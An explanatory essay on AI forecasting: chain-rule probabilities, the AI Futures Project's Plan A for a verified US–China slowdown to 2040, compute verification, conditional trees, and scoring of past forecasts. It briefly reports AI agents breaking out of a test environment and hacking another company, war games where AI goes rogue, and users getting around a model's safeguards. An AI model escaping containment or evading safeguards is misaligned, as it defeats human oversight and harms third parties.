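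A percentage on a list of conditions doesn't always need a range. If a forecaster thinks the chance of avoiding war is between 60% and 80%, with an average of 70%, she can use 70% as long as her doubts about the different conditions are unrelated. Multiplying the averages then gives exactly the same joint probability as averaging the products over the ranges. If her doubts have a common cause, as in the earlier example of whether today's approach to AI scales, multiplying the averages can give a much lower joint probability than averaging the products.

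Ranges are most useful for quantities that must pass a threshold, such as a horizon, a price or a level of computing power. For example, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave the running-cost condition in the 2043 estimate a probability of 16% after spreading the possibilities over ten levels of computing power. The probability would have been close to zero if they had used only their estimate for the brain.

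### Conditions that nobody listed

A range covers only the quantities that a forecaster has thought to include. Until August 2026, the AI Futures model let a company benefit from better training methods as soon as it discovered them. In reality, the company must first train a new model, which takes time. When the group added this step, very fast takeoffs became less likely. Wider ranges for the existing parameters would have made the forecast vaguer without representing the missing delay. The group noted that it might still have overlooked similar things.

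A forecaster can allow for such gaps by adjusting the model's answer by hand. Halstead's parameters gave a 70% chance of an AC by January 2030, and he reduced it to 60%. In terms of the chain rule, he added a condition that nothing outside the model gets in the way and gave it a probability of about 86% (0.60 ÷ 0.70). One of the obstacles he had in mind was that AI might become technically brilliant while its honesty and judgment improved more slowly, so a company would still need people to supervise it.

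Factors that a model leaves out can speed up progress, even though most surprises on large projects cause delay. In his notes, Halstead mentioned rumors of unused gains in pretraining, which the model's inputs didn't properly reflect and which might make progress in 2026 faster than the trend. Nobody has shown that those gains caused the acceleration METR reported. But the first big surprise after the August update was faster progress, and a correction that only lowered the probabilities would have made the forecast worse.

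An allowance for unknown problems should also shrink when someone identifies one of them. If Halstead added a separate condition for AI's judgment and kept his 86% unchanged, he would count the same risk twice. He would need to estimate how much of the 14% covered that risk, move that part to the new condition, and leave the rest for problems that are still unidentified.

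## Splitting a governance milestone into conditions: a US–China agreement on AI

The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Whether somebody will do so is a separate question. A forecaster can split that question into conditions in the same way, but most of the conditions depend on government decisions, which are harder to extrapolate than what engineers can build.

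In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, the most detailed description of a deliberate slowdown. In this scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In its announcement, *AI 2040*, the group calls the plan "a recommendation, not a prediction", but considers it plausible enough to aim for.

### Testing a plan by writing it out

Kokotajlo explained the group's method, scenario scrutiny, in August on a podcast from Lawfare, a site about law and national security. It involves testing a policy by describing, step by step, a plausible world in which a government carries it out. He says many ambitious plans for AI fail this test, or at least turn out to have problems their supporters hadn't noticed.

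In the scenario, Congress passes a modest transparency law in 2027, and AI dominates the presidential election of 2028. The winner then makes a deal with China. The two countries agree not to let AI rapidly improve itself, to publish their AI research, and to admit each other's inspectors to the data centers where companies train new models. Other countries join over the next year or two. AI continues to improve up to a limit that the US and China raise together until the mid-2030s, when they pause at AI about as good as the best human experts. They use those AIs to work out how to make superintelligence safe, and build it in 2040.

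Writing out the years after the deal is signed, which a short policy paper could skip, forces an author to ask what happens if the deal collapses in, say, 2033. By then the world might have 10 or 100 times as much computing power as when the deal began, so the new race to superintelligence would be faster than the one the deal had stopped. Kokotajlo's rough guess is that ten times the computing power makes research three times as fast, and a hundred times makes it about ten times as fast. To guard against this, the scenario lets either government destroy the new data centers with built-in kill switches. As a cruder alternative, the United States could build its new data centers in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the rival could easily seize them.

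The American decisions in the story are not meant to be realistic. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that America makes only good choices, while every other country behaves as it naturally would and tries to thwart America when it has a reason to. The scenario can therefore help a forecaster judge how likely a deal is to work if an American president seriously tries for one, but it offers much less evidence about whether a president will try.

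Kokotajlo wants a harsher test, a war game in which someone is assigned to make the plan fail. His example is the Battle of Midway in 1942. In one of Japan's own war games, the officer playing the Americans ambushed the Japanese fleet from the north and destroyed it. The planners dismissed the result because they believed the Americans didn't know the fleet was coming. The Americans did know, and they attacked much as he had in the game. In a July interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo said his group had run about 100 war games about AI. The United States and China quite often agree to unplug their data centers, though not in most games, and they usually do it too late, after a superintelligent AI has gone rogue.

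### The six conditions

A forecaster first needs a milestone, which here could be a verified agreement between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040. A signing ceremony would be a poor test of whether the milestone has been reached, because Kokotajlo expects ongoing cooperation more than a one-time treaty. He compares it to the cooperation between Washington and Moscow during the Second World War, with hundreds of officials in constant contact. Reaching the milestone would not guarantee a good outcome, since he cites roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if the governments follow Plan A.

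Much of the story is unnecessary for this milestone. The deal could last without data centers in Mongolia, and Kokotajlo says it could work without any way of destroying them, though at greater risk. Six conditions remain, each judged on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

1. The governments still have time to act before anyone builds superintelligence.
2. Both see uncontrolled AI development as a serious danger to themselves.
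3. They find terms that both accept.
4. The technology for verifying the agreement is ready when it starts.
5. They declare and inspect nearly all AI chips, and nobody can build superintelligence with the rest.
6. The agreement outlasts changes of government and stays in force until 2040.

**Time.** In the scenario, the deal begins in about 2029, a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, had a median forecast of 2030, but Kokotajlo already thought that was rather late. In November, Lifland and colleagues said a Superhuman AI Researcher was likely in 2027. If they are right, a president who takes office in January 2029 may have very little time to make the deal, and the current administration might have to make it instead.

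**Danger.** The two governments don't have to fear the same thing. Kokotajlo gives three reasons for wanting a deal: people might lose control of AI, a president or company chief might use it to become a dictator, and a country afraid of falling behind might start a war. He thinks any one of them could persuade somebody who rejects the other two. Alexander expects Chinese leaders to share the American worries and to have another reason, because they are losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie. The probability of this condition should account for all these reasons.

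**Terms.** The deal would make AI research public, so the United States would give up its lead in algorithms, which Kokotajlo calls a serious concession to China. In return, the scenario's agreement locks in an American lead in computing power. He has no strong opinion about the exact terms and expects negotiators to add and remove them until both sides accept the result. The condition is therefore that both sides can accept some deal that slows AI down and lets inspectors in.

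**Verification.** Alexander wrote in July that verification technology would take one to two years to develop, which would be in time for a 2029 deal if somebody funds the work now. He had recently recommended grants to organizations developing it, so he knows something about the field but may be inclined to expect success.

The inspectors' main task is to distinguish training, which produces new AI models, from inference, which runs finished models for customers. Kokotajlo thinks builders could make a data center very inefficient for training by limiting how fast its chips exchange data. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists several things inspectors could check now or in the near future, including how much computing power a developer has, where it is, and how much of it goes to training.

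A working paper, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, describes a more ambitious system. It would record every pass through an AI model, including when it ran and on what hardware. Other computers would repeat some of the calculations to check the records, and operators would wipe the machines' memory to remove any hidden work. These parts still need development. In a first test, the engineering company Amodo Design took about 24 hours to wipe one rack of machines and appears to have left more than 100 terabytes unwiped. Designers could avoid some of these problems by keeping long-term storage out of the racks.

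Money is a smaller problem. According to 80,000 Hours, the first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and later equipment would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data center.

**Chips.** The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in data centers that are the size of small cities and use as much electricity as a power station produces, and the governments could find many of the others through sales records. New chips are easier to trace because few companies can design or manufacture them. Some of those companies are in other countries, whose governments would also need to help.

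Suppose China hides the remaining 1.5% of its chips. By Kokotajlo's rough rule, research with that fraction of the computing power would go about seven times more slowly. If superintelligence was only a year away when the deal began in 2029, the hidden project might finish in 2036. But the rule leaves out the new chips that an open project would have bought in the meantime. The AI Futures Project calculates that the hidden project would take more than a decade. In both cases, a later deal would leave the hidden project less work to do.

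**Durability.** Arms control treaties are the obvious precedent, and their record is mixed. Alexander notes that START and New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, together lasted a few decades. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years.

An agreement that began in 2029 would have to survive at least two American presidential elections, in 2032 and 2036, and enormous upheaval. Even with AI slowed down, only 8% of Americans in the scenario still have paid work by 2036–37. But Kokotajlo expects both countries' reasons for keeping the deal to grow stronger every year, because a breakdown would destroy the new data centers their economies had come to depend on.

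### An agreement that needs less technology

Some of these conditions depend on how much AI development the agreement is meant to allow. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft international agreement to forestall superintelligence. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs and ban dangerous research. The researchers wrote that the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments put it into effect at the time, but that the political will for it didn't exist.

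That can be consistent with Alexander's one to two years, because the two proposals require different things. Plan A lets companies keep training better AI, so inspectors need equipment that can examine the work in progress. Governments that mainly want to stop the work can fall back on a simpler method. *Article VII* of the draft treaty accompanying Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It* requires chips to be switched off when inspectors can't be sure what the chips are doing, and requires inspectors to keep checking that they stay off.

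Verification technology is hardly a separate condition for an agreement like this, because poor technology makes the agreement more expensive without preventing it. But the second and third conditions become harder to meet, because governments would have to be worried enough to switch off machines that had cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and to agree on who would bear the losses. A forecaster who gave verification technology an 80% chance under Plan A could treat it as certain under the draft treaty, but if the chance of acceptable terms then fell from 50% to 40%, the combined chance of the two conditions would still be 40%.

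The AI Futures Project includes a shutdown, called Plan S, among its own options. In the comments on the project's announcement, someone who worked on the scenario told critics that Plan S was a serious proposal and might even be better than Plan A.

### How much optimism the deal requires

If the six conditions are equally likely, each needs a probability of 68% for the deal to have a 10% chance, and 89% for it to have a 50% chance. The last condition requires the agreement to last the 11 years from 2029 to 2040. For a 68% chance of lasting that long, its risk of collapse must average no more than about 3.4% a year. For an 89% chance, the risk must average no more than about 1% a year.

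Plan A puts the chance of its own proposal "or something like it" at 5–20%, according to 80,000 Hours. On the Lawfare podcast, recorded on 3 August, the host said that Kokotajlo had since raised his own estimate from 15% to 18%, after the Hugging Face incident in July, in which OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked another company. Kokotajlo didn't dispute the figures.

| Chance of the whole deal | Whose figure | Probability needed for each of six conditions |
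|---|---|---|
| 5% | Bottom of the authors' range | 61% |
| 10% | Illustration | 68% |
| 15% | Kokotajlo, before the incident | 73% |
| 18% | Kokotajlo, after the incident | 75% |
| 20% | Top of the authors' range | 76% |
| 50% | Illustration | 89% |

Plan A's rise from 15% to 18% is small, since a single condition rising from 50% to 60% would produce it. His estimate for Plan D, the default of racing to superintelligence as fast as possible, changed more, falling from 30% to 20%. If his probabilities add up to 100%, seven of the ten points that Plan D lost must have gone to something other than Plan A. The scenario describes two other options that don't involve a deal. In Plan C, the United States uses its lead of perhaps six months to slow down briefly for safety. In Plan B, it also holds China back, by means ranging from strict export controls to sabotage or missile strikes.

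The published figures may also refer to an easier milestone than the one above, because "something like it" could include a deal that starts in 2029 and collapses in 2034. If 18% is only the chance that such a deal begins, and a forecaster gives it a 50% chance of lasting until 2040, her figure for the full milestone is 9%.

### Is the politics possible?

The most common objection is that the scenario describes chips and inspections in great detail but takes the politics for granted. One admiring reader of the announcement pointed out that the scenario seems to require American leaders to accept by 2028 that there is a race to superintelligence and that AI policy is inseparable from relations with China. Most politicians today see AI policy and relations with China as unrelated. In the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter suspected that much of the piece was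 too "out there" to persuade the people who would have to carry it out.

Some invented figures show how much this objection matters. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance to there being enough time, 80% each to verification technology and chips, and 50% each to the three mainly political conditions: danger, terms and durability. Her total is:

0.60 × 0.80² × 0.50³ = 4.8%

Making verification technology and chip inspections certain to succeed would raise the probability of an agreement to only 7.5%. Raising the probability of each political condition from 50% to 63% would double it. On these figures, the political conditions are a larger obstacle than the technical ones, so readers who spend most of their time on the technical supplements are studying the smaller obstacle.

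Kokotajlo replies that the critics are right to find the deal unlikely, but that people have often misjudged how quickly political opinion can change. The Trump administration had opposed almost all AI regulation, then ordered a halt to the deployment of one of Anthropic's Claude models because of fears that users could get around the model's safeguards. The order shows that a government can act fast, but it is weaker evidence for an agreement with China. The administration could stop an American company's product on its own authority, whereas Plan A would need a rival's consent and years of inspections.

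The same reader also warned that if voters and politicians come to believe that superintelligence is near and dangerous, the government might take over the AI companies. The deal doesn't require private ownership, since inspectors could visit a government data center as easily as a private one, but a government might keep its own AI program secret. In the comments on *An international AI slowdown is ready whenever politicians*, one person objected that inspectors wouldn't be able to see classified sites and that national security officials would resist giving up an advantage in such an important technology. Another commenter replied that countries could punish anyone who refused access and slow secret projects in other ways. A government takeover could therefore leave American leaders more able to sign a deal, but make their compliance harder to verify.

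### Does the bargain suit both sides?

An American official might well ask why the leading country should publish its research. Kokotajlo answers that loss of control, dictatorship and war threaten that country too. He argues that even someone who wanted to become a dictator should worry that another person would win.

Only people who take at least one of those dangers seriously will find this answer persuasive, so the third condition depends heavily on the second. A forecaster judging the terms should therefore assume that both governments are already worried when they negotiate.

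Chinese leaders may also be reluctant to accept the bargain. China would gain access to American algorithms but accept a lasting disadvantage in computing power, and foreign inspectors would examine its data centers. Alexander's argument that an enforced tie is better than losing works only while Chinese leaders believe they are losing. If they expected to catch up within a few years, a permanent American advantage would seem too much to accept in return for a tie. The further ahead American companies are, the more China gains from a deal and the more the United States gives up. News such as METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled could therefore make Chinese leaders more interested in a deal and American leaders less willing to offer one.

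### What inspectors can't see

A commenter on the announcement argued that researchers would probably discover a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. If they published it, inspecting large data centers would no longer prevent people from building superintelligence. He wanted governments to restrict what AI researchers may tell one another, as they restrict information about nuclear weapons. This is almost the opposite of Plan A, which calls for open research.

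Another commenter replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power, so small groups are unlikely to find such a method. If that figure is right, controlling chips also slows most of the search for better algorithms. The remaining 10% could still matter a great deal over a decade, and nobody can be sure where a breakthrough will come from. Plan A also includes measures to slow algorithmic progress directly, and a supporter of the plan said the critic had understated them.

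If officials from both countries oversaw closed research and somebody discovered an extremely efficient method, both governments would know the method but the public wouldn't. Each government could then secretly run it on a small number of chips without the other being able to tell. The agreement would survive only if both feared the result enough to hold back without being watched. The critic accepted that this would still be very bad news, but thought any delay was worth having.

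One contributor to the scenario mentioned a variant, Plan A*, that avoids part of the trade-off. It would limit the supply of chips much more strictly, while algorithms would be expected to keep improving, though more slowly. He thought that in many cases this alone would gain 15 to 30 years. Plan A lets the stock of chips grow, so a discovery that lets AI run on less hardware would be more dangerous under Plan A than under Plan A*.

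### Conditions that people can change

People reading the forecast can partly decide whether the two governments negotiate, but not whether today's approach to AI can produce superintelligence, which is a fact about the technology that nobody yet knows. A president deciding whether to pursue Plan A should therefore assume that he does and estimate the probability of the remaining conditions, leaving out the chance that he chooses it. His figure could easily be several times higher than a forecaster's. Publishing a low probability can also make an agreement less likely, if officials read it as a reason not to try.

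People choosing what to work on can compare how much effort could change the likelihood of each condition. For example, engineers could make the fourth condition much more likely by building verification devices before a deal. Kokotajlo also recommends smaller steps governments could take now, such as tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers, and requiring companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research.

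Kokotajlo regrets that little important happens in the scenario until the deal with China. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, partly because Americans want AI regulation whatever China does. Chinese companies also rely heavily on American advances, so slowing American research would slow theirs too. Domestic regulation could provide more time, show China that the United States is serious, and give both sides a working example to copy, though an agreement doesn't require it. The AI researcher Richard Ngo similarly criticizes the group's constant talk of a race with China, which he says strengthens the attitude that makes a deal difficult. Kokotajlo thinks Ngo may be right.

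People can also act against the conditions. Companies can lobby against a treaty, and a government can cheat on it, whereas the physical limits on making chips cheaper don't change in response to engineers' efforts. The possibility of deliberate opposition is a good reason to use war games as well as written scenarios.

A warning incident, meaning an accident or attack that convinces people of the danger, could change several conditions at once. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #179 Part 2* that after the Hugging Face incident, two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act to deal with AI that escapes its safeguards. An incident could also lead officials to accept terms they had rejected and make later governments reluctant to leave the agreement.

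Return to the forecaster who gave 50% to each of the three political conditions. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a serious warning incident. With one, each political condition has an 80% chance, and without one, each has a 30% chance. The average for each is still 50%, but the chance of all three is now:

0.40 × 0.80³ + 0.60 × 0.30³ = 22%

Multiplying the three 50% figures gave 12.5%. With her other figures unchanged, her total for the deal rises from 4.8% to 8.5%. Almost all of that total comes from futures with an incident, where the deal has a 20% chance, compared with 1% without one.

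The war games suggest, however, that an incident big enough to change governments' minds may come only when AI is already very powerful. If an incident lowered the chance of having enough time from 60% to 20%, the overall probability would be 3.2%, below her original figure. A small incident in 2026 that leads to serious preparation could therefore improve the chance of an agreement more than a larger one in 2029. An incident might also push the countries apart, for example if each blamed the other's AI for an attack.

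### The talks so far

In late November 2026, the United States and China were talking about AI risks, but none of their reported agreements would limit how fast anyone develops AI. In September they agreed to hold regular talks, and the White House said the next would take place by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese government called them an "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Since "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, the American name doesn't show that the two sides are discussing superintelligence in Plan A's sense.

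The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the talks were meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. This would be useful practice for cooperation, but a much smaller step than letting the other side's inspectors watch the tests. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted the United States to stay ahead.

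The two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, for the third time in 2026. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a further agreement to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. A financial news site is weak evidence for such an important diplomatic agreement, so a forecaster should wait for either government to confirm it.

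These statements are some evidence for the second condition, since both governments now publicly describe AI as a shared risk. They provide little evidence about the third, because neither government has publicly offered to slow its AI development if the other does the same. Even the incident channel has reached only the first of the usual stages, an announcement, unless the two governments can show that it is working.

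Other events have made terms harder to agree on. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected. Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved after the meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The leaders expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

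## Scoring the conditions against events

Nobody knows yet whether the 2043 forecast was right, because the deadline Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set, 1 January 2043, is still 16 years away as of late November 2026. If transformative AGI hasn't arrived by then, that won't settle much, because forecasters who gave it a 10% or 40% chance also thought it probably wouldn't. The conditions are easier to learn from, since news about some of them comes out every month.

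### Turning a condition into a question

A condition like "cheap, capable robots" is too vague to score. A forecaster has to choose something to count, a threshold, a date and a source for the answer.

Whether a forecast appears correct can depend on what the scorer counts. In 2016 the machine learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. By 2023, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders recount, American regulators had approved about 200 algorithms for radiology. Someone counting approvals might have thought Hinton nearly right, but job advertisements for radiologists were rising, and the profession had just reported a worldwide staff shortage.

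The date for checking a condition should be early enough to be useful. The 2043 estimate requires about 40 million new robots a year, and it may not be clear until 2042 whether companies can build that many. A forecaster could instead ask whether they will build 500,000 in 2030, which would leave 12 years to reach 40 million by growing 44% a year. Missing that target wouldn't rule out the milestone, because production could start late and grow faster. But Tesla took 13 years to go from a few hundred cars a year, roughly the number of robots Boston Dynamics was selling in 2023, to a million.

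To choose among several questions, she can work out how far each answer would move her forecast on average. Suppose she gives transformative AGI by 2043 a 10% chance and is considering two questions about 2030:

- Will AI do a full day's accounting for under $200? She gives this 50%. A yes would raise her forecast to 16% and a no would lower it to 4%, so the average change is 6 percentage points.
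- Will AI do most of the world's legal work? She gives this 1%. A yes would raise her forecast to 60% and a no would lower it to 9.5%, so the average change is 0.01 × 50 + 0.99 × 0.5, or about 1 point.

The accounting question is the better one to watch, even though a yes to the legal question would change her forecast much more. For each question, the average of her two possible new forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, equals her current 10%. If it didn't, she would already expect her forecast to rise or fall, and should change it now.

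Required conditions have a simple formula. Let P be the joint probability and c the overall chance that one condition is met. If the condition fails, her forecast drops to zero, and if it is met, her forecast rises to P ÷ c. The average change is:

c × (P/c − P) + (1 − c) × P = 2P(1 − c)

The least likely condition is therefore the most informative. With the 2043 figures as rough values of c, learning whether running cost will fall far enough would move the 0.4% estimate by an average of 0.67 percentage points, compared with 0.04 for learning whether a depression will derail progress.

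### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute has built a method around this idea, which it calls the value of information. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as the world's population falling below 5,000.

They began by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. In about an hour, each person estimated the chance of extinction, named events that would change that estimate a lot, and gave the new estimate that would follow each one. The events usually came at three dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070, and had to be at least 10% likely. The answers form a tree in which each event makes the final outcome more or less likely. Unlike the conditions on a list, the events don't have to be necessary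 for the outcome.

The researchers then turned the events into 75 precise questions. They looked for ways a question could resolve as "yes" even if the intended event hadn't happened, or "no" even if it had, and adjusted thresholds that made the answer too predictable. One question is whether AI systems will have restricted people's lives on a large scale by 2030. Stopping at least 5% of a country's eligible voters from voting in a national election would count, as would freezing the assets of 1% of its population for over a year.

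Finally, eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their view of extinction risk. The researchers compared 13 of the new questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. The table shows the top three questions from each group and the share of the forecasters' uncertainty that answering each was expected to remove.

| Question | Origin | Uncertainty removed |
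|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems restrict people's lives on a large scale | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Success at aligning superintelligent AI | Forecasting sites | 0.28% |
| A long-standing bet on the Turing test | Forecasting sites | 0.27% |
| Brain emulation | Forecasting sites | 0.23% |

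Nine of the 13 new questions were more informative than all ten popular ones. Among questions about the period to 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). For 2050 to 2070 they were 11 times as informative, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

The comparison slightly favors the method, because people often forecast popular questions out of interest in the questions themselves, not as clues to extinction. Only eight forecasters took part, and they spent no more than a minute on some estimates. They were predicting how they would change their minds, which nobody can check until the first questions resolve in 2030. Even the best question would leave about 94% of their uncertainty.

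The most informative question also depends on who is asking. In the Institute's related study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, people worried about AI mostly chose questions about alignment research, while sceptics chose lethal technologies and demonstrations of harm. Two people who disagree about 2043 should therefore each name the results that would change their own mind. If both accept a third person's list, they may spend years watching events that change neither one's mind. Readers can try the method with Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), where the public can forecast extinction and four of the most informative indicators, separately and in combination.

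### Todd's forecasts, 18 months later

Benjamin Todd wrote 80,000 Hours' case for AGI by 2030 in March 2025, and readers accused him of believing AI companies' hype. In October 2026 he scored it in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and concluded that he had been too cautious. His central claim was that four drivers of AI progress (pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer thinking and agent scaffolding) would keep working through 2028. All four have kept working so far, with two years left in the forecast.

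His numbers did less well. The article had described what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if trends continued. By his count, about three of those descriptions were on track and three or four were too slow. He made more formal forecasts after joining the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in August 2025:

| Quantity | Todd's forecast | Latest result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 | Much too slow |
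| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 | Much too slow |
| 80% time horizon | 6 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 | On track, he thinks |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at end of 2025 | Could be on track |
| Annual revenue of leading AI companies | $225 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026, for OpenAI and Anthropic | Possibly too fast |

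"On track" may overstate progress on the time horizon. His own updated article for 80,000 Hours put it at three hours in September, so it would have to double in under four months to reach six by the end of the year.

Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts of progress were too slow. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. A score that climbs from 2% to 4% has doubled, and further doublings would take it to 8%, 16% and 32%, though it is natural to expect only another two points next time.

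Other forecasters did worse. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised within six months took six to 18 months to arrive.

Almost everyone underestimated how fast AI would progress in mathematics. In December 2024, the median answer from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd gave such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one of the prize problems, though mathematicians could take years to validate the solution.

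These results are good evidence that AI's abilities in mathematics and programming have grown faster than expected, but weaker evidence that forecasters underestimate the pace of change in every area. Todd chose which forecasts to score, and his two clear misses were both on benchmarks, so a single wrong belief about the trend could have caused both. He and most other forecasters also correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now.

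### Grading *AI 2027*

Forecasts with deadlines are often graded as hits or misses. The State of AI Report, an annual review by investors, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 of its own forecasts. This method is easy to follow, but a forecast can get the same grade whether the event comes a month late or never.

The AI Futures Project measured lateness instead. It gave each prediction in *AI 2027* a pace, with 1 meaning that events were keeping up with the scenario and 0.5 that they were moving half as fast. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall pace at about 65%, though the individual results varied widely:

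- The scenario had scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best real score was 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- The leading company's value reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months late.
- Computing power mostly grew on schedule, except perhaps in the largest training run.
- The 80% time horizon was on pace with the group's original model, but it had grown only two-thirds as fast as a published graph that contained an error.

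The 65% also depends on how the group combined the results. Averaging all 15 predictions gives 75%, but seven of them were about computing power, which the group considered less central than AI's abilities, so it averaged by category instead.

AI's speed-up of software research received the lowest grade, partly because the group had revised its starting point. After the group published the scenario, METR's trial found that AI had slowed programmers down. The group then lowered its estimate for early 2025, so its new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year. One author conceded, in a comment for the AI Futures Project, that the grade was arguably too harsh.

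The group converts a pace into a date by dividing the scenario's timetable by that pace. In *AI 2027*, the takeoff to superintelligence begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would begin about 32 months after publication (21 ÷ 0.65), around the end of 2027. The group moved this estimate to mid-2028 because it expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow.

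In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace from 65% to 70–90%. At 75%, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. However, the group had also stopped grading the predictions about benchmarks in mid-2025, which included the very slow SWE-bench result, and those about computing power in late 2025. The rise therefore doesn't by itself show that AI sped up in 2026, although METR's November report suggests that it did, at least at Anthropic.

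The group considered public awareness of AI its biggest error because the survey it had chosen to measure awareness showed no progress. It also found no sign that the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects, which happens by mid-2026 in the scenario. But Chinese models were about seven months behind the American leaders, close to the predicted six.

A single pace hides these differences. Dividing the time to each event by 0.75 assumes that all the later events will be delayed in proportion, but a merger of China's AI companies depends on a political decision that might never be made. A forecaster would do better to grade each condition separately.

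### The 2043 list after three and a half years

The evidence is strongest for the first condition, algorithms. On its Capabilities Index, the research group Epoch AI scored GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 126 and GPT-4o, released fourteen months later, at 129. By August 2026 the best score was about 161. Benchmarks can mislead, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites a review that found 42% of the questions in one popular mathematics test to be invalid. But flawed questions can't explain hundreds of AI solutions to open mathematical problems, if most of them hold up. This evidence raises the 60% estimate, though not to near certainty, because the algorithms must also handle nursing, teaching and other work that has no answer key.

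The 40% for fast learning stays about the same. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test of whether AI can improve at a complex board game through experience, and the first results suggest that it struggles. Redwood Research, by contrast, expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete some software projects that would take people years, provided the results were easy to check and the work needed few new ideas. The test results and the forecast both fit Sanders's argument that AI learns quickly where a computer can score each attempt, but they don't show that it could learn nearly every human job that way.

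Running cost is harder to score because the prices companies publish are for tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The condition concerns the price of work:

cost per task = (price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ success rate) + cost of checking

The price per token, per task and per hour of human work can move in different directions, as this invented example shows. Suppose the price falls from $10 to $1 per million tokens, but the AI now thinks for much longer and uses 10 million tokens per attempt instead of 200,000. If its success rate rises from 50% to 80%, the cost per successful task, before checking, rises from $4 to $12.50. If the old task took a person one hour and the new one takes eight, the cost per hour of human work falls from $4 to $1.56. Paying somebody $50 to check the new work raises that to $7.81.

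The best evidence about the 16% is indirect. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 40% chance to AGI needing 10²² operations a second or more, which is at least ten million H100 chips for each human equivalent. Today's models do valuable mathematics and programming for paying customers, and no company could offer that if each copy needed ten million chips. If a forecaster rules out the four bands that make up this 40% and spreads their probability over the other six, the 16% becomes 26%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders could reply, as Sanders did about self-driving cars, that the remaining abilities may take far more computing power, so a forecaster could reasonably raise the figure by less. A replacement for the silicon transistor still looks unlikely to help in time, since the six major improvements Allyn-Feuer and Sanders examined took between 12 and 40 years to go from prototype to mass production.

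Success at mathematics and software is weak evidence that robots will be cheap or plentiful, so it leaves the 60% estimate for robots unchanged. Impressive demonstrations shouldn't change it much either, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders already expected capable robots. They mainly doubted the price and quantity, and evidence on those would have to come from sales and factory output.

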